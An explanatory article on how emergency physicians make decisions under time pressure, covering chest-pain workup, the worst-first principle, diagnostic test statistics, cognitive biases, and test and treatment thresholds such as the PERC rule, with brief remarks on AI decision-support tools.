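# Emergency Department Decisions Under Time Pressure and the Worst-First Principle as a Model for AI Decision Support

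## How an emergency department works and the decisions it makes

A hospital's emergency department treats people who arrive without an appointment, at any hour, with anything from a sprained ankle to a stopped heart. Emergency physicians first have to establish whether a patient is in danger, whereas physicians in an ordinary clinic try to find out what is wrong, and emergency patients often go home without a firm diagnosis. Emergency physicians follow the worst-first principle, which means considering and excluding conditions that could kill or disable before harmless ones, even when the harmless ones are more likely. The principle is based on a judgement about which errors are worse, since a missed heart attack can kill a patient, while a needless blood test wastes some money and an hour or two.

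Hospitals now also use software in these decisions. AI decision support gives a clinician a risk score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation, but the clinician remains responsible. Like clinicians, its developers must weigh missed emergencies against less harmful false alarms, and they decide, explicitly or by default, how many false alarms to accept for each emergency caught.

### From arrival to disposition

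Chest pain is a good example of how an emergency department works. It accounts for more than 6.5 million emergency visits a year in the United States (Goyal, 2021, *The 2021 Chest Pain Guidelines*), and its causes range from a pulled muscle to a heart attack. A typical patient might be a 58-year-old woman whose chest has felt tight for an hour.

If she calls an ambulance, its crew make the first decisions. They record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The two main US heart associations jointly recommend recording and reading it within ten minutes of first medical contact (ACC/AHA, 2025). The crew look above all for ST-segment elevation, a pattern that typically means a complete blockage of a coronary artery. If they see it, they drive her to a hospital that can reopen the artery with a catheter, and ring ahead so that the team is waiting. The goal is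 to get the first device into the artery within 90 minutes of first contact. Her tracing shows no ST-segment elevation, but that is only mildly reassuring, since many patients with a partial blockage have a normal ECG. The crew repeat the tracing on the way if the pain persists.

At the door a triage nurse takes over. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The nurse does this using a few questions, the crew's account and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Meanwhile, a technician records another ECG and takes it to an attending physician (the fully qualified doctor in charge), who reads it without having met the patient. This safeguard takes time and interrupts the physicians. *A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs* followed 1,768 such tracings in one academic department. It found that the technician needed a median of 2.8 minutes to get each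 one confirmed, and that the tracings interrupted the attending physicians an average of 14.6 times a day.

Next, one physician must take on her case. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (Martini, Monas and Hodgson, 2026) describes an Arizona department where software assigns new arrivals to physicians in rotation, up to 17 per physician in a shift. The attending physician is responsible for every scan, including those that doctors in training order.

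The first decision at the bedside is often whether to act at once (Croskerry, 2002, *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*). *How to think like an emergency care provider* (Al-Azri, 2020) describes this as judging how much time there is to act and how much to think. A patient in collapse gets treatment before anyone takes a proper history. This woman is stable, so the physician can ask about the pain and examine her, but must be quick. *Time Motion Analysis of Emergency Physician Workload in Urgent Care Settings* timed 601 first assessments and found that they took 7.4 minutes on average. By the end of the assessment, the physician has a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the complaint with the dangerous ones at the top, and orders tests to work through it.

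Her most important test measures troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. While the laboratory runs the test, the physician sees other patients. Under the *2021 Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021), one sample can be enough if the level is very low and the pain began at least three hours earlier. Her pain began too recently, so a nurse draws a second sample an hour or two after the first, and the physician looks at both the level and the change between samples. According to the American College of Cardiology's *2022 ACC Expert Consensus on Acute Chest Pain* (2022), protocols like this rule out a heart attack in about two thirds of patients with chest pain and leave about a quarter at intermediate risk. Intermediate-risk patients need longer observation and often a scan of the heart or its arteries.

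The attending still has to decide the disposition, which is whether she goes home, to observation, to a ward or to intensive care. Gulati and colleagues define low risk as a chance below 1% of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days, and consider it reasonable to send such patients home without urgent cardiac testing. They want stable patients to hear about their own risk, the radiation and cost of further tests, and the alternatives. The attending's decision also depends on other people's circumstances. An admission needs a free bed, and without one she would stay in the department as a boarder. Al-Azri lists social, economic and administrative factors among those that make the choice hard in borderline cases.

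Both her troponin levels are low, and she goes home without a known cause for her chest pain. In PSNet's *In Conversation with…Pat Croskerry, MD, PhD* (2010), Croskerry said he gives such patients the discharge diagnosis "chest pain not yet diagnosed" so that the next doctor does not start from a wrong diagnosis.

### What sets these decisions apart

A cardiologist in a clinic asks many of the same questions as an emergency physician, but has a referral letter, old test results and appointments that bring in one patient at a time. The emergency physician has usually never met the patient. Al-Azri cites research that found gaps in the available information in a third of emergency visits, and more often in critical cases. Emergency physicians also cannot control when patients arrive. In the PSNet interview, Croskerry contrasted the work with that of a bank teller, who would not consider serving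 eight or ten customers at once. An emergency physician treats up to about a dozen patients at a time, and six ambulances may arrive together.

Some evidence suggests that workload affects physicians' decisions. Martini and colleagues analysed nearly 288,000 visits over six years and compared patients by their place in the physician's queue that day. After adjustment for age, urgency and complaint, the predicted share who got a CT scan with injected contrast fell from 21.8% for the first patient to 19.6% for the seventeenth. The share who got a scan without contrast, the usual kind for a suspected stroke or head injury, stayed about the same. The effect is small, and a patient's place in the queue only approximates how busy the physician was. The researchers did not examine patients' outcomes, so it is unclear whether the missing scans were needed.

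Westbrook and colleagues recorded 6.6 interruptions an hour for each doctor in the emergency department of a 400-bed teaching hospital, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*. Doctors were interrupted during 11% of tasks, and they were slow to return to some of these and never returned to others. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) shadowed 20 physicians for one day shift each at a Los Angeles hospital in 2019. The physicians spent a median of 34% of the shift at the computer and 27% with patients, and the longest unbroken stay at any bedside lasted under 22 minutes.

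It is much less certain whether these distractions and interruptions harm patients. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* and found only one that directly examined task errors. They concluded that the evidence does not establish a causal link to patient harm. Some interruptions also bring information a physician needs at once, such as an ECG done at triage.

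Croskerry's 2002 article is the usual source for the idea that emergency physicians work at an exceptional "decision density". He wrote that a physician may manage up to ten patients at a time and see about three new ones an hour. Each patient requires many small judgements. For one X-ray, the physician must decide whether it shows the right patient and the right side, whether the exposure is reasonable, and whether an odd shadow is abnormal or a harmless variant. An abnormal blood-gas result may take up to ten decisions to explain. By this count, a patient who needs a full work-up may require hundreds of decisions, and a shift involves thousands.

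Croskerry's "thousands" of decisions is an estimate, and the one attempt at a count found far fewer. *Experienced cognitive load in the emergency department. A prospective study* (Appelboom, Groenen and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) in three Dutch departments and recorded 1,364 decisions over 45 shifts, or about 30 a shift. Much of the gap comes from what counts as a decision. The observers logged the evaluation of a result as one decision, while Croskerry would count every check within it. The residents also saw fewer than five patients a shift, a fraction of Croskerry's load. "Thousands" is therefore best read as a rough figure for small checks at a busy North American pace.

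Of the 592 decisions that researchers classified in the Dutch data, 146 were requests for further tests, 52 were discharges and only three were diagnoses. The residents gave 88% of single decisions the lowest complexity rating. They rated their mental effort at a median of 5.5 out of 9 for a whole shift, compared with 1 for a single decision, so the strain seems to build up over many easy decisions.

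The last unusual feature of emergency work is how little feedback physicians get. Once the woman with chest pain leaves, her physician may never learn whether the decision was right unless she comes back. Croskerry complained in 2010 that patients disappear into intensive care or the morgue and the department learns nothing from them. Physicians therefore have little to correct a mistaken sense of how likely a condition is. This matters because interpreting a test result requires an estimate of that likelihood made before the test.

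### What a test result means

That prior estimate is the pretest probability, the chance before a given test that a patient has a condition. If 100 of 1,000 patients like the woman above are having a heart attack, the pretest probability is 10%. This is realistic. In the studies behind the common chest-pain protocols, as Gulati and colleagues list them, 5% to 22% of patients had the outcome the researchers were looking for.

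Now give all 1,000 a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, and the remainder, here 20%, is the false-alarm rate. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic; modern troponin protocols miss far fewer heart attacks.)

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
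|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The predictive values come from the rows of the table. Of the 270 patients with a positive result, 90 are having a heart attack, so the positive predictive value is 33%. Of the 730 with a negative result, 720 are not having one, so the negative predictive value is 98.6%. The post-test probability is one patient's chance of having a heart attack once the result is known. It rises from 10% to 33% after a positive result and falls to 1.4% after a negative one, so even a negative result would leave her above the 1% threshold for low risk.

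Bayes's rule gives the same answers without a table. It is simplest in odds:

post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. A pretest probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Multiplying the same pretest odds by 0.125 gives odds of 1 to 72, or a probability of 1.4%.

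Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive values depend on how common the condition is among the patients tested. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were having a heart attack, the same test would flag 9 of them, along with 198 patients who were not. A positive result would then be right about 4% of the time, and a patient with a negative result would still have a roughly 0.1% chance of having a heart attack.

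A high predictive value can therefore depend more on the patients than on the test. *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* examined 855 triage ECGs, 222 of which a computer had labelled normal, and put the negative predictive value of that label at 99%. A cardiologist disagreed with the computer on 13 of the 222. Two emergency physicians reviewed those 13, and one of them thought that a single tracing would have changed the patient's care. But only 0.57% of the patients had the ST-elevation pattern, according to *Triage ECGs*, a review of the study on the emergency medicine blog REBEL EM. Labels of "normal" assigned at random would have been right about that pattern more than 99% of the time, so the high predictive value is weak evidence that the computer reads ECGs well. The researchers concluded that physicians might safely stop reviewing the "normal" tracings,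 while REBEL EM suggests only that they could read them later.

Physicians on shift do not do these calculations. Croskerry describes them as informal Bayesians at best, who match the patient against remembered cases. They typically neglect the base rate, meaning how common each condition is. A physician who treats every explanation for pain when breathing in as equally likely will test too often for a clot in the lung, and then put too much weight on a positive result.

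Most tests return a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. The American College of Cardiology, for example, regards troponin as a continuum of risk, with no detectable level that is entirely normal. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the sensitivity of the imaginary test to 99% and reduces its specificity to 50%. Among the original 1,000 patients, it now misses one heart attack instead of ten but causes 450 false alarms instead of 180. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. A useless test gives a straight diagonal line, and a better one gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner, where a test would catch every case without a false alarm. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy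 one. It doesn't show the operating point, which is the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at which a physician, rule or model actually works. Reducing misses without adding false alarms requires a better test or more information about the patient.

The AI tools available to emergency departments fall roughly into four kinds. Risk scores turn a patient's age, vital signs and results into a probability of an event such as a cardiac arrest or an admission. Alerts run in the background of the electronic record and notify staff when a score crosses a cut-off, for instance for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image and ECG readers label a tracing, or mark a suspected bleed on a scan and move it up the radiologist's worklist. Language-model assistants draft the clinical note from a recording of the conversation, sort patients' messages, or answer a physician's question about a case.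 In *The EM Physician's AI Stack*, the emergency physician Shuhan He (2026) argues that any tool becomes clinical decision support once it influences triage, diagnosis, testing, treatment or disposition, and that physicians should then demand its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as they would for a blood test. The paper's red lines include letting an AI output decide disposition.

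## Worst-first reasoning: how physicians look for dangerous conditions

Physicians who follow the worst-first principle work in a set order, which Al-Azri describes as part of an eight-step model of emergency care. They first treat any immediate threat to the patient's life, organs or limbs. They then match the complaint to a short, memorised list of dangerous conditions that could cause it, and exclude or control each one. They look for the most likely condition only after that, using the history, examination and tests that medical students learn as the normal route to a diagnosis.

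These steps need different kinds of thinking. When a patient has collapsed, physicians recognise a familiar pattern and follow a resuscitation protocol. When they look for the most likely diagnosis, they reason slowly and deliberately. They use both kinds of thinking to search for hidden threats, which Al-Azri considers one of the hardest parts of emergency care because a patient who looks well can deteriorate within moments.

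### The list for chest pain

Croskerry wrote that, for most complaints, emergency physicians carry a mental list of "the top five or so" diagnoses to exclude. His five for chest pain appear below, with the usual first checks for each.

| Condition | What goes wrong | What the physician checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | A blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle until it dies | ECG and repeated troponin tests |
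| Unstable angina | Blood flow to the heart muscle drops, but the muscle survives | The history and ECG, since troponin can stay normal |
| Aortic dissection | The inner wall of the body's main artery tears | How the pain began, and the pulses and blood pressure in both arms; a CT scan if suspicion remains |
| Tension pneumothorax | Air trapped around a lung presses on the heart and both lungs | Breathing, blood pressure and breath sounds on each side |
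| Pericarditis | The sac around the heart becomes inflamed | Whether the pain changes with posture, and the ECG |

The 58-year-old woman with a tight chest has normal blood pressure and air entering both lungs, so the physician can dismiss a tension pneumothorax within a minute. If she were collapsing from one, the physician would let the air out at once, without waiting for an X-ray. A dissection is unlikely if her pain built up gradually and the pulses in her arms match, and pericarditis is unlikely if lying down makes no difference. Two low troponin results make a heart attack very unlikely. Unstable angina is harder to exclude because no blood test settles it, so the physician has to rely on her account of the pain, her ECGs and her risk factors. None of these checks brings a probability to zero, so "excluding" a condition means finding it unlikely enough to stop looking.

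Croskerry said that his list was not exclusive. It omits pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, although the same article uses that condition as its example of a worst case for pain when breathing in. Al-Azri's list for chest pain has ten entries, including pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and a ruptured oesophagus. His list for abdominal pain has 14, including a heart attack. Two physicians who follow the same principle can therefore rule out different conditions.

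iEM Student's *An upside-down cake*, a post on a teaching website for medical students, warns against filling the list of possible dangerous conditions with exotic diseases. It describes a student who, asked about pain under the right ribs, immediately proposed a cyst caused by a rare parasite. The list should include conditions that are less common than a cold but turn up regularly, such as pulmonary embolism or bleeding around the brain.

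### Other ways to reach a diagnosis

Koyfman and Long (2025) recall in *Pediatric Emergency Medicine Approach*, an emergency medicine textbook chapter, that medical students learn to put the most likely conditions at the top of the differential diagnosis and return to rare ones if time allows. An old saying advises doctors who hear hoofbeats to think of horses, not zebras. Koyfman and Long pass on a teacher's amendment that emergency physicians should watch for "lions, tigers, and bears", meaning dangerous conditions. They also concede that these conditions are relatively rare, so a list ordered by likelihood would usually put the right answer nearer the top.

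Koyfman and Long (2025), in *Emergency Medicine Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same textbook, compare the two approaches to sport. Almost every other specialty plays to win, which means finding the diagnosis, whereas emergency medicine "plays not to lose". Emergency physicians try to prevent immediate harm and stabilise patients without knowing what is wrong with them, and they may never find out. Koyfman and Long attribute much of the frustration that other specialists feel with emergency medicine to this difference. Other fields share the mindset to a degree, but it does not underlie every encounter. They also acknowledge that emergency physicians will miss some life-threatening diseases that develop slowly or present in subtle or unusual ways.

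*Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a teaching text from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM), describes a 71-year-old man with pain in his right flank. He probably has a kidney stone, but he may have an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill him. A physician who works in order of likelihood starts with the stone, while one who works worst-first rules out the aneurysm before settling on the stone. SAEM and Croskerry also describe four other strategies, which would lead to different first steps.

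| Strategy | What the physician does about the flank pain | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Sees severe pain, vomiting and blood in the urine, and recognises a stone | An aneurysm can look the same |
| Hypothesis testing | Draws up a short list from the earliest clues, then chooses the questions and tests that will best shorten it | The physician accepts a favourite too early |
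| Exhaustive method | Gathers every available fact, then searches the pile for a diagnosis | It takes too long and uses too many tests |
| Event-driven treatment | Treats the pain or a falling blood pressure, watches the response and adjusts | The physician reacts to trouble instead of anticipating it |

Physicians combine these strategies. A patient who cannot breathe needs event-driven treatment, which physicians often pair with a search for the worst case, according to SAEM. Each item on a worst-first list is also a hypothesis that the physician tries to refute. Worst-first reasoning therefore mainly changes the order in which physicians test hypotheses and when they may stop.

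SAEM associates pattern recognition with experienced clinicians and worst-first reasoning with less experienced ones, who favour it because it is least likely to end in catastrophe. Croskerry, by contrast, calls worst-first reasoning almost a defining sign of decision-making in emergency departments, whoever the clinician is. He considers the exhaustive method a habit of novices, but adds that experienced physicians may return to it when they are short of sleep.

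### Evidence that physicians reason this way

In *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process*, Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2025) used head-mounted cameras to record 24 hours of work by 11 attending physicians at one US academic centre. They later played clips back to each physician and asked what the physician had been thinking. One physician described the department's doctrine as "worst is first", and said that physicians will probably test for a terrible diagnosis if the symptoms fit it, but have more leeway when nothing life-threatening is in question. The interviews took place an average of 59 days after filming, so the physicians may have reconstructed some of their reasoning rather than remembered it.

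Better evidence comes from what physicians believed when they ordered a test. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,138 patients enrolled at 12 US emergency departments and one in New Zealand between 2003 and 2006. Patients became eligible when a physician ordered a test for pulmonary embolism, and the physician recorded an opinion about the case before seeing the result. In 6,514 cases (80%), the physician thought another diagnosis was more likely. In 67%, the physician put the chance of an embolism below 15%. Within 45 days, 6.9% of the patients turned out to have a clot in the lung or a deep vein.

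This is what worst-first reasoning predicts, since a physician who tested only for the most likely condition would rarely have ordered these tests. But every patient in the study had a test, so the figure doesn't show how often physicians think of an embolism and decide not to test, or never think of it at all. It also doesn't show why they tested, because a physician would fill in the form the same way whether they were worried about a lawsuit or about the patient. Kline and colleagues regard the pattern as a sign of too much testing, and they mention fear of lawsuits and the easy availability of blood tests and scans as possible causes.

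Physicians might not need a list if they could see at a glance who is in danger. *Accuracy of 'My Gut Feeling'* (Cabrera, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) tested this at the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Minnesota. Physicians were given a patient's age, sex, main complaint, first vital signs and means of arrival, and could look at the patient for up to 30 seconds. They could greet the patient briefly but not ask questions. They then judged whether the patient was "sick", where the patient would end up and what the diagnosis was. "Sick" meant having a condition that could threaten life or limb or cause disability if missed or untreated. A week later, two researchers compared the answers with the patients' records. Residents made 63% of the 662 judgements, which covered 289 patients.

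| Judgement after 30 seconds or less | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sick or not sick | 73.9% | 83.3% |
| Admitted or sent home | 80.8% | 75.3% |
| Intensive care or another bed, among admitted patients | 33.9% | 96.9% |

The physicians named the right diagnosis 54% of the time. Attending physicians did slightly better than residents on most measures, but the differences were not statistically significant.

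These first impressions are useful but not safe to rely on alone. The physicians' "sick" or "not sick" judgements were correct about 80% of the time, but calling every patient "not sick" would have been correct about 65% of the time. They missed about a quarter of the sick patients, and about one in seven patients they judged not sick was sick. The study left out patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, who are the easiest to recognise, so sensitivity might have been higher if they had been included. Cabrera and colleagues concluded that a first impression is a reasonable start to an assessment but not enough to complete it.

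Their study draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, a review by Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, describes System 1 as almost instantly producing one or more possible diagnoses, which the physician then works through with System 2. The theory has critics, and Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions may fit neither system. Even so, the theory helps explain why the list is useful. The list gives System 2 a set of conditions to check that does not depend on what System 1 suggested.

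### The case against the strategy, and Croskerry's reply

Croskerry calls worst-first reasoning a form of value-induced bias, meaning that the seriousness of a condition sways the physician towards finding it. He compares it to the way radiologists "overread" images, and says that clinical decision rules, which are checklists physicians use to identify when a test is unnecessary, are partly meant to reduce this bias.

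A related objection is that the strategy encourages base-rate neglect, because physicians who dwell on remote possibilities will overestimate them. Suppose a patient has a 3% chance of a pulmonary embolism, but a physician considering four explanations gives each a 25% chance. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity comes back positive, the probability should rise from 3% to about 12%. The physician who started at 25% will believe it is 60%, and may put the patient on blood thinners for a clot that probably isn't there.

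Worst-first reasoning does not require this mistake, because a physician can believe that an embolism is unlikely and still test for it on the grounds that missing one would be much worse than an unnecessary test. The physicians in Kline and colleagues' study mostly seem to have separated how likely an embolism was from how harmful it would be to miss one. They usually said that embolism was not the most likely diagnosis, and their estimates ranked patients well. Clots were found in 3.0% of patients whose estimated chance of having one was below 15%, and in 31.1% of those whose estimated chance was above 40%. The evidence that physicians misjudge probability is therefore weaker than the evidence that they test often.

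The strategy also depends on personal experience. Physicians judge a condition to be more common when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A physician who has just seen a headache turn out to be bleeding around the brain will suspect a bleed in the next patient with a headache. Croskerry warns that personal lists of dangerous conditions can lead physicians to order too many tests. The lists can also have gaps, because a physician who has never seen a dissection may not think of one. SAEM adds that physicians who concentrate on ruling out the worst conditions will often diagnose less serious diseases late or miss them.

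Croskerry responds to the complaint about remote possibilities by conceding that erring on the side of caution will lead to too many tests, but he says many would consider this "an acceptable downside". He gives no numbers to support this judgement. The downsides include risks to patients, since CT scans expose them to radiation and to contrast dye that can harm the kidneys. Whether extra testing is acceptable therefore depends on the condition, the test and the patient's pretest probability.

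Croskerry has a stronger argument in what he calls a cognitive forcing strategy, a deliberate habit that makes physicians consider every critical diagnosis, whatever their first impression. *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (Sibbald, Abdulla et al., 2022) reports that failure to think of a diagnosis is a leading cause of diagnostic error in emergency departments. Going through a list in one's head takes seconds and exposes nobody to radiation. The drawbacks begin when physicians order a test for every item instead of using the history and examination to dismiss some of them. Croskerry gives no figures for how many missed emergencies the habit prevents, so the case for it rests on its logic and on long use. Software that suggests possible diagnoses works in a similar way. Sibbald and colleagues report that it reduces diagnostic error by a small but significant amount,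 though few clinicians have adopted it.

Croskerry calls the alternative "playing the odds," which means deciding that a patient does not have a disease because it is rare, without evidence that excludes it. He accepts that this usually works, since harmless conditions far outnumber serious ones. But an aortic dissection can at first resemble constipation, and a physician who plays the odds will send that patient home. Croskerry suspects that physicians do this more when they are tired.

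### How physicians fail to reach the list

A forcing habit helps only if the physician uses it, and several of the 30 biases and failed mental shortcuts that Croskerry lists interfere with its use. He describes these errors but does not measure how common they are, and he notes that few researchers have studied them in medicine.

Anchoring means fixing on an early feature of the case and adjusting too little when new facts arrive. In SAEM's example, a 45-year-old man comes in during winter with a headache and nausea that are worse in the morning and fade during the day. A physician who anchors on a passing illness may never consider carbon monoxide, which could be leaking from a heater at home. Old records can also be the anchor. Croskerry describes a patient diagnosed with migraine on six visits in a year. Migraine is the most likely explanation for the seventh headache, but people with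 migraine can also have bleeding around the brain. He therefore suggests physicians assess the current complaint before they read the old notes.

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it. The man with flank pain has blood in his urine, the physician writes "kidney stone", and nobody checks his aorta. Physicians can also make this mistake when the first diagnosis is itself dangerous. Croskerry points out that a dissection can produce the symptoms and ECG of a heart attack. If the physician stops at "heart attack" and gives a clot-dissolving drug to save time, the result may be catastrophic. Physicians therefore need to finish the list of dangerous conditions even when an early item seems to fit.

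Triage cueing begins before the physician arrives. A nurse or paramedic has to judge urgency from a very short assessment, and Croskerry argues that this brevity magnifies every bias that physicians are prone to. Where the patient is sent then shapes what the physician expects to find. In Croskerry's example, triage staff send a patient with blurred vision to the eye room, but the cause is methanol poisoning. A worst-first list may not help, because the physician may consult the wrong one. Al-Azri's list for a painful, red eye, for example, contains seven eye conditions and no poisons. Croskerry advises physicians not to hesitate to move a patient elsewhere in the department.

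Time pressure makes all of this worse. One physician told Manojlovich and colleagues that when teams are moving quickly, people do not discuss the differential explicitly "and then we end up missing things". Another said that on busy shifts physicians ignore decision rules and simply order the X-ray. Haste can therefore cause both missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Some physicians in the study write out the full differential, which also shows the next doctor what they were worried about. Manojlovich and colleagues suggest that pairs of physicians routinely present cases to each other, since a colleague who has not seen the patient is not committed to a first impression.

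### What the patient is left with

Like the woman with chest pain, patients often leave a worst-first assessment knowing only which conditions have been ruled out. SAEM tells students that they may never make the final diagnosis, and that ruling out life-threatening conditions matters more than correctly naming a harmless one.

Physicians disagree about how patients respond to worst-first reasoning. According to the iEM Student post, patients come to find out which disease they have, and may distrust a physician who seems satisfied with ruling out diseases they had never heard of. Some refuse a scan for a torn aorta because they are worried about a heart attack like the one that killed an uncle. One physician interviewed by Manojlovich and colleagues thought that patients also want to know what they don't have, and described going through the results with them as a critical part of the job.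 Both views are physicians' impressions, and neither source asked patients.

The post ends with advice to tell patients at discharge which symptoms should bring them back. A physician who has excluded the dangerous causes may still be wrong, and a patient who believes the tests found "nothing" may wait too long to return.

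## When to stop testing: thresholds and acceptable miss rates

Physicians looking for a dangerous condition have to decide how unlikely it must be before they stop testing. Formulas for this decision show which facts and values it depends on and why it is almost always right to stop before the probability reaches zero.

### Acting without another test

The simplest case is a physician who has no more tests to run and must either treat or not. Suppose a patient may have a clot in the lung, the probability of a clot is p, and the treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding. Treating is a mistake if there is no clot, which has a probability of 1 − p. Call the cost of that mistake C_FP, for "false positive". Withholding treatment is a mistake if there is a clot, and its cost is C_FN, for "false negative". Over many such patients, treating costs an average of (1 − p) × C_FP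 and withholding costs an average of p × C_FN. Treating is therefore better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The treatment threshold depends only on how bad a missed diagnosis is relative to a needless treatment. If missing a clot is ten times as bad as treating a patient who has none, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At that probability there are ten patients without a clot for every patient with one, so the harm of treating the ten equals the harm of missing the one. A physician who thought the two errors equally bad would treat at 50%, and one who thought a miss 100 times worse would treat at about 1%. Worst-first reasoning amounts to this calculation with a high ratio. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating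 a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

The treatment threshold depends on the patient as well as the disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which clinicians read invented cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. Their choices implied that they would treat a stable inpatient only when the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80%, but an unstable one at 3.4%. A shortage of beds raises the threshold for admission, since a needless admission then also takes a bed from another patient.

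### Deciding whether to test

Emergency physicians can usually also run a test before they decide. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out when testing is worthwhile. Their method weighs doing nothing against testing patients and treating only those who test positive.

Four things determine the result. The sick patients whom the test finds gain B, the benefit of treatment. The healthy patients with a false alarm lose R, the harm of treating someone who isn't sick. Everyone who has the test loses Rt, the harm of the test itself. The accuracy of the test decides how many patients fall into the first two groups, so TPR stands for its sensitivity (the true-positive rate) and FPR for its false-alarm rate. Testing does more good than harm when

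p × TPR × B > (1 − p) × FPR × R + Rt

and solving for p gives the test threshold:

test threshold = (FPR × R + Rt) / (FPR × R + TPR × B)

This example uses illustrative numbers and measures every harm on a scale where a death is 1. Treatment cuts a sick patient's risk of dying by 20 percentage points (B = 0.2), treating a healthy patient is as bad as a 2% risk of death (R = 0.02), and the test is as bad as a 0.2% risk (Rt = 0.002). The test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The threshold is then (0.001 + 0.002) / (0.001 + 0.18), or about 1.7%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients on either side of it.

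| Effect of testing 1,000 patients | Pretest probability 1% | Pretest probability 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented among sick patients found | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Harm to healthy patients treated by mistake | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harm from the test itself | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Net effect | 1.2 worse off | 2.4 better off |

Most of the threshold in this example comes from the harm of the test. If the test were harmless, the threshold would fall to 0.55%, the point at which a positive result raises the probability to 9%. That is the treatment threshold for the 10:1 error-cost ratio used here. Below 0.55%, even a positive result would not justify treatment, so there would be no reason to run the test. De Rooij and colleagues' formula leaves out the test's harm, but they warn that a harmful or costly test may not be worth running on a patient whose probability is only just above the threshold.

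There is also an upper limit, which Pauker and Kassirer called the test-treatment threshold. Above it, which is about 44% in the example, a physician should treat without testing, because a negative result would too often be wrong. Physicians come close to treating without testing when they give a blood thinner before the scan. They planned to do so for 351 of the 8,138 patients in the 13-hospital study of pulmonary embolism by Kline and colleagues.

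### A rule for not testing

The best-known published test threshold is 1.8%, for pulmonary embolism. The example's 1.7% is close, but its inputs are invented, so the match doesn't confirm either figure. Jeffrey Kline, an emergency physician, and four co-authors calculated the 1.8% threshold with Pauker and Kassirer's method in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004). They were concerned about overuse of the D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolving clot in the blood. The test misses few clots but gives many false positives, and a positive result often leads to a CT scan. In the later 13-hospital study, 2,797 of 6,019 D-dimer tests were positive, although fewer than 7% of the patients had a clot.

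Kline's group then looked for patients whose risk was below the threshold. They had recorded 21 facts about each of 3,148 patients at ten US hospitals, and they used a statistical model to select eight of those facts as the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC). A patient meets the criteria if they are under 50, have a pulse below 100 and an oxygen saturation of at least 95%, and have no coughed-up blood, oestrogen treatment, earlier clot, recent surgery or serious injury, or swelling in only one leg. If a patient meets all eight, a physician who already thinks an embolism unlikely can skip even the blood test.

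The first trial of the rule was encouraging but too small to show whether the miss rate was below the threshold. Among 1,427 patients whose physicians had ordered a D-dimer test, 8% had an embolism, compared with 1.4% of those who met all eight criteria (confidence interval 0.5% to 3.0%).

Kline and colleagues designed the 13-hospital study to settle this. They classed 1,666 of the 8,138 patients as very low risk because these patients met all eight criteria and their physicians had put the chance of an embolism below 15%. Within 45 days, 15 of the 1,666 had a clot and one had died of cancer, a combined rate of 1.0% (confidence interval 0.6% to 1.6%). The rule cleared only about a fifth of the patients, but 362 of those it cleared had undergone a CT scan that was completely normal.

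The rule depends on the physician's own judgement. Meeting the eight criteria multiplies the odds of a clot by about 0.17, so it brings the risk below 1% only if fewer than about 6% of the patients had a clot to begin with. Kline and colleagues warned that clots might be too common among patients elsewhere, and advised each hospital to try the rule on its own patients before relying on it. Their study couldn't show what would happen if physicians stopped testing, because every patient in it had a test.

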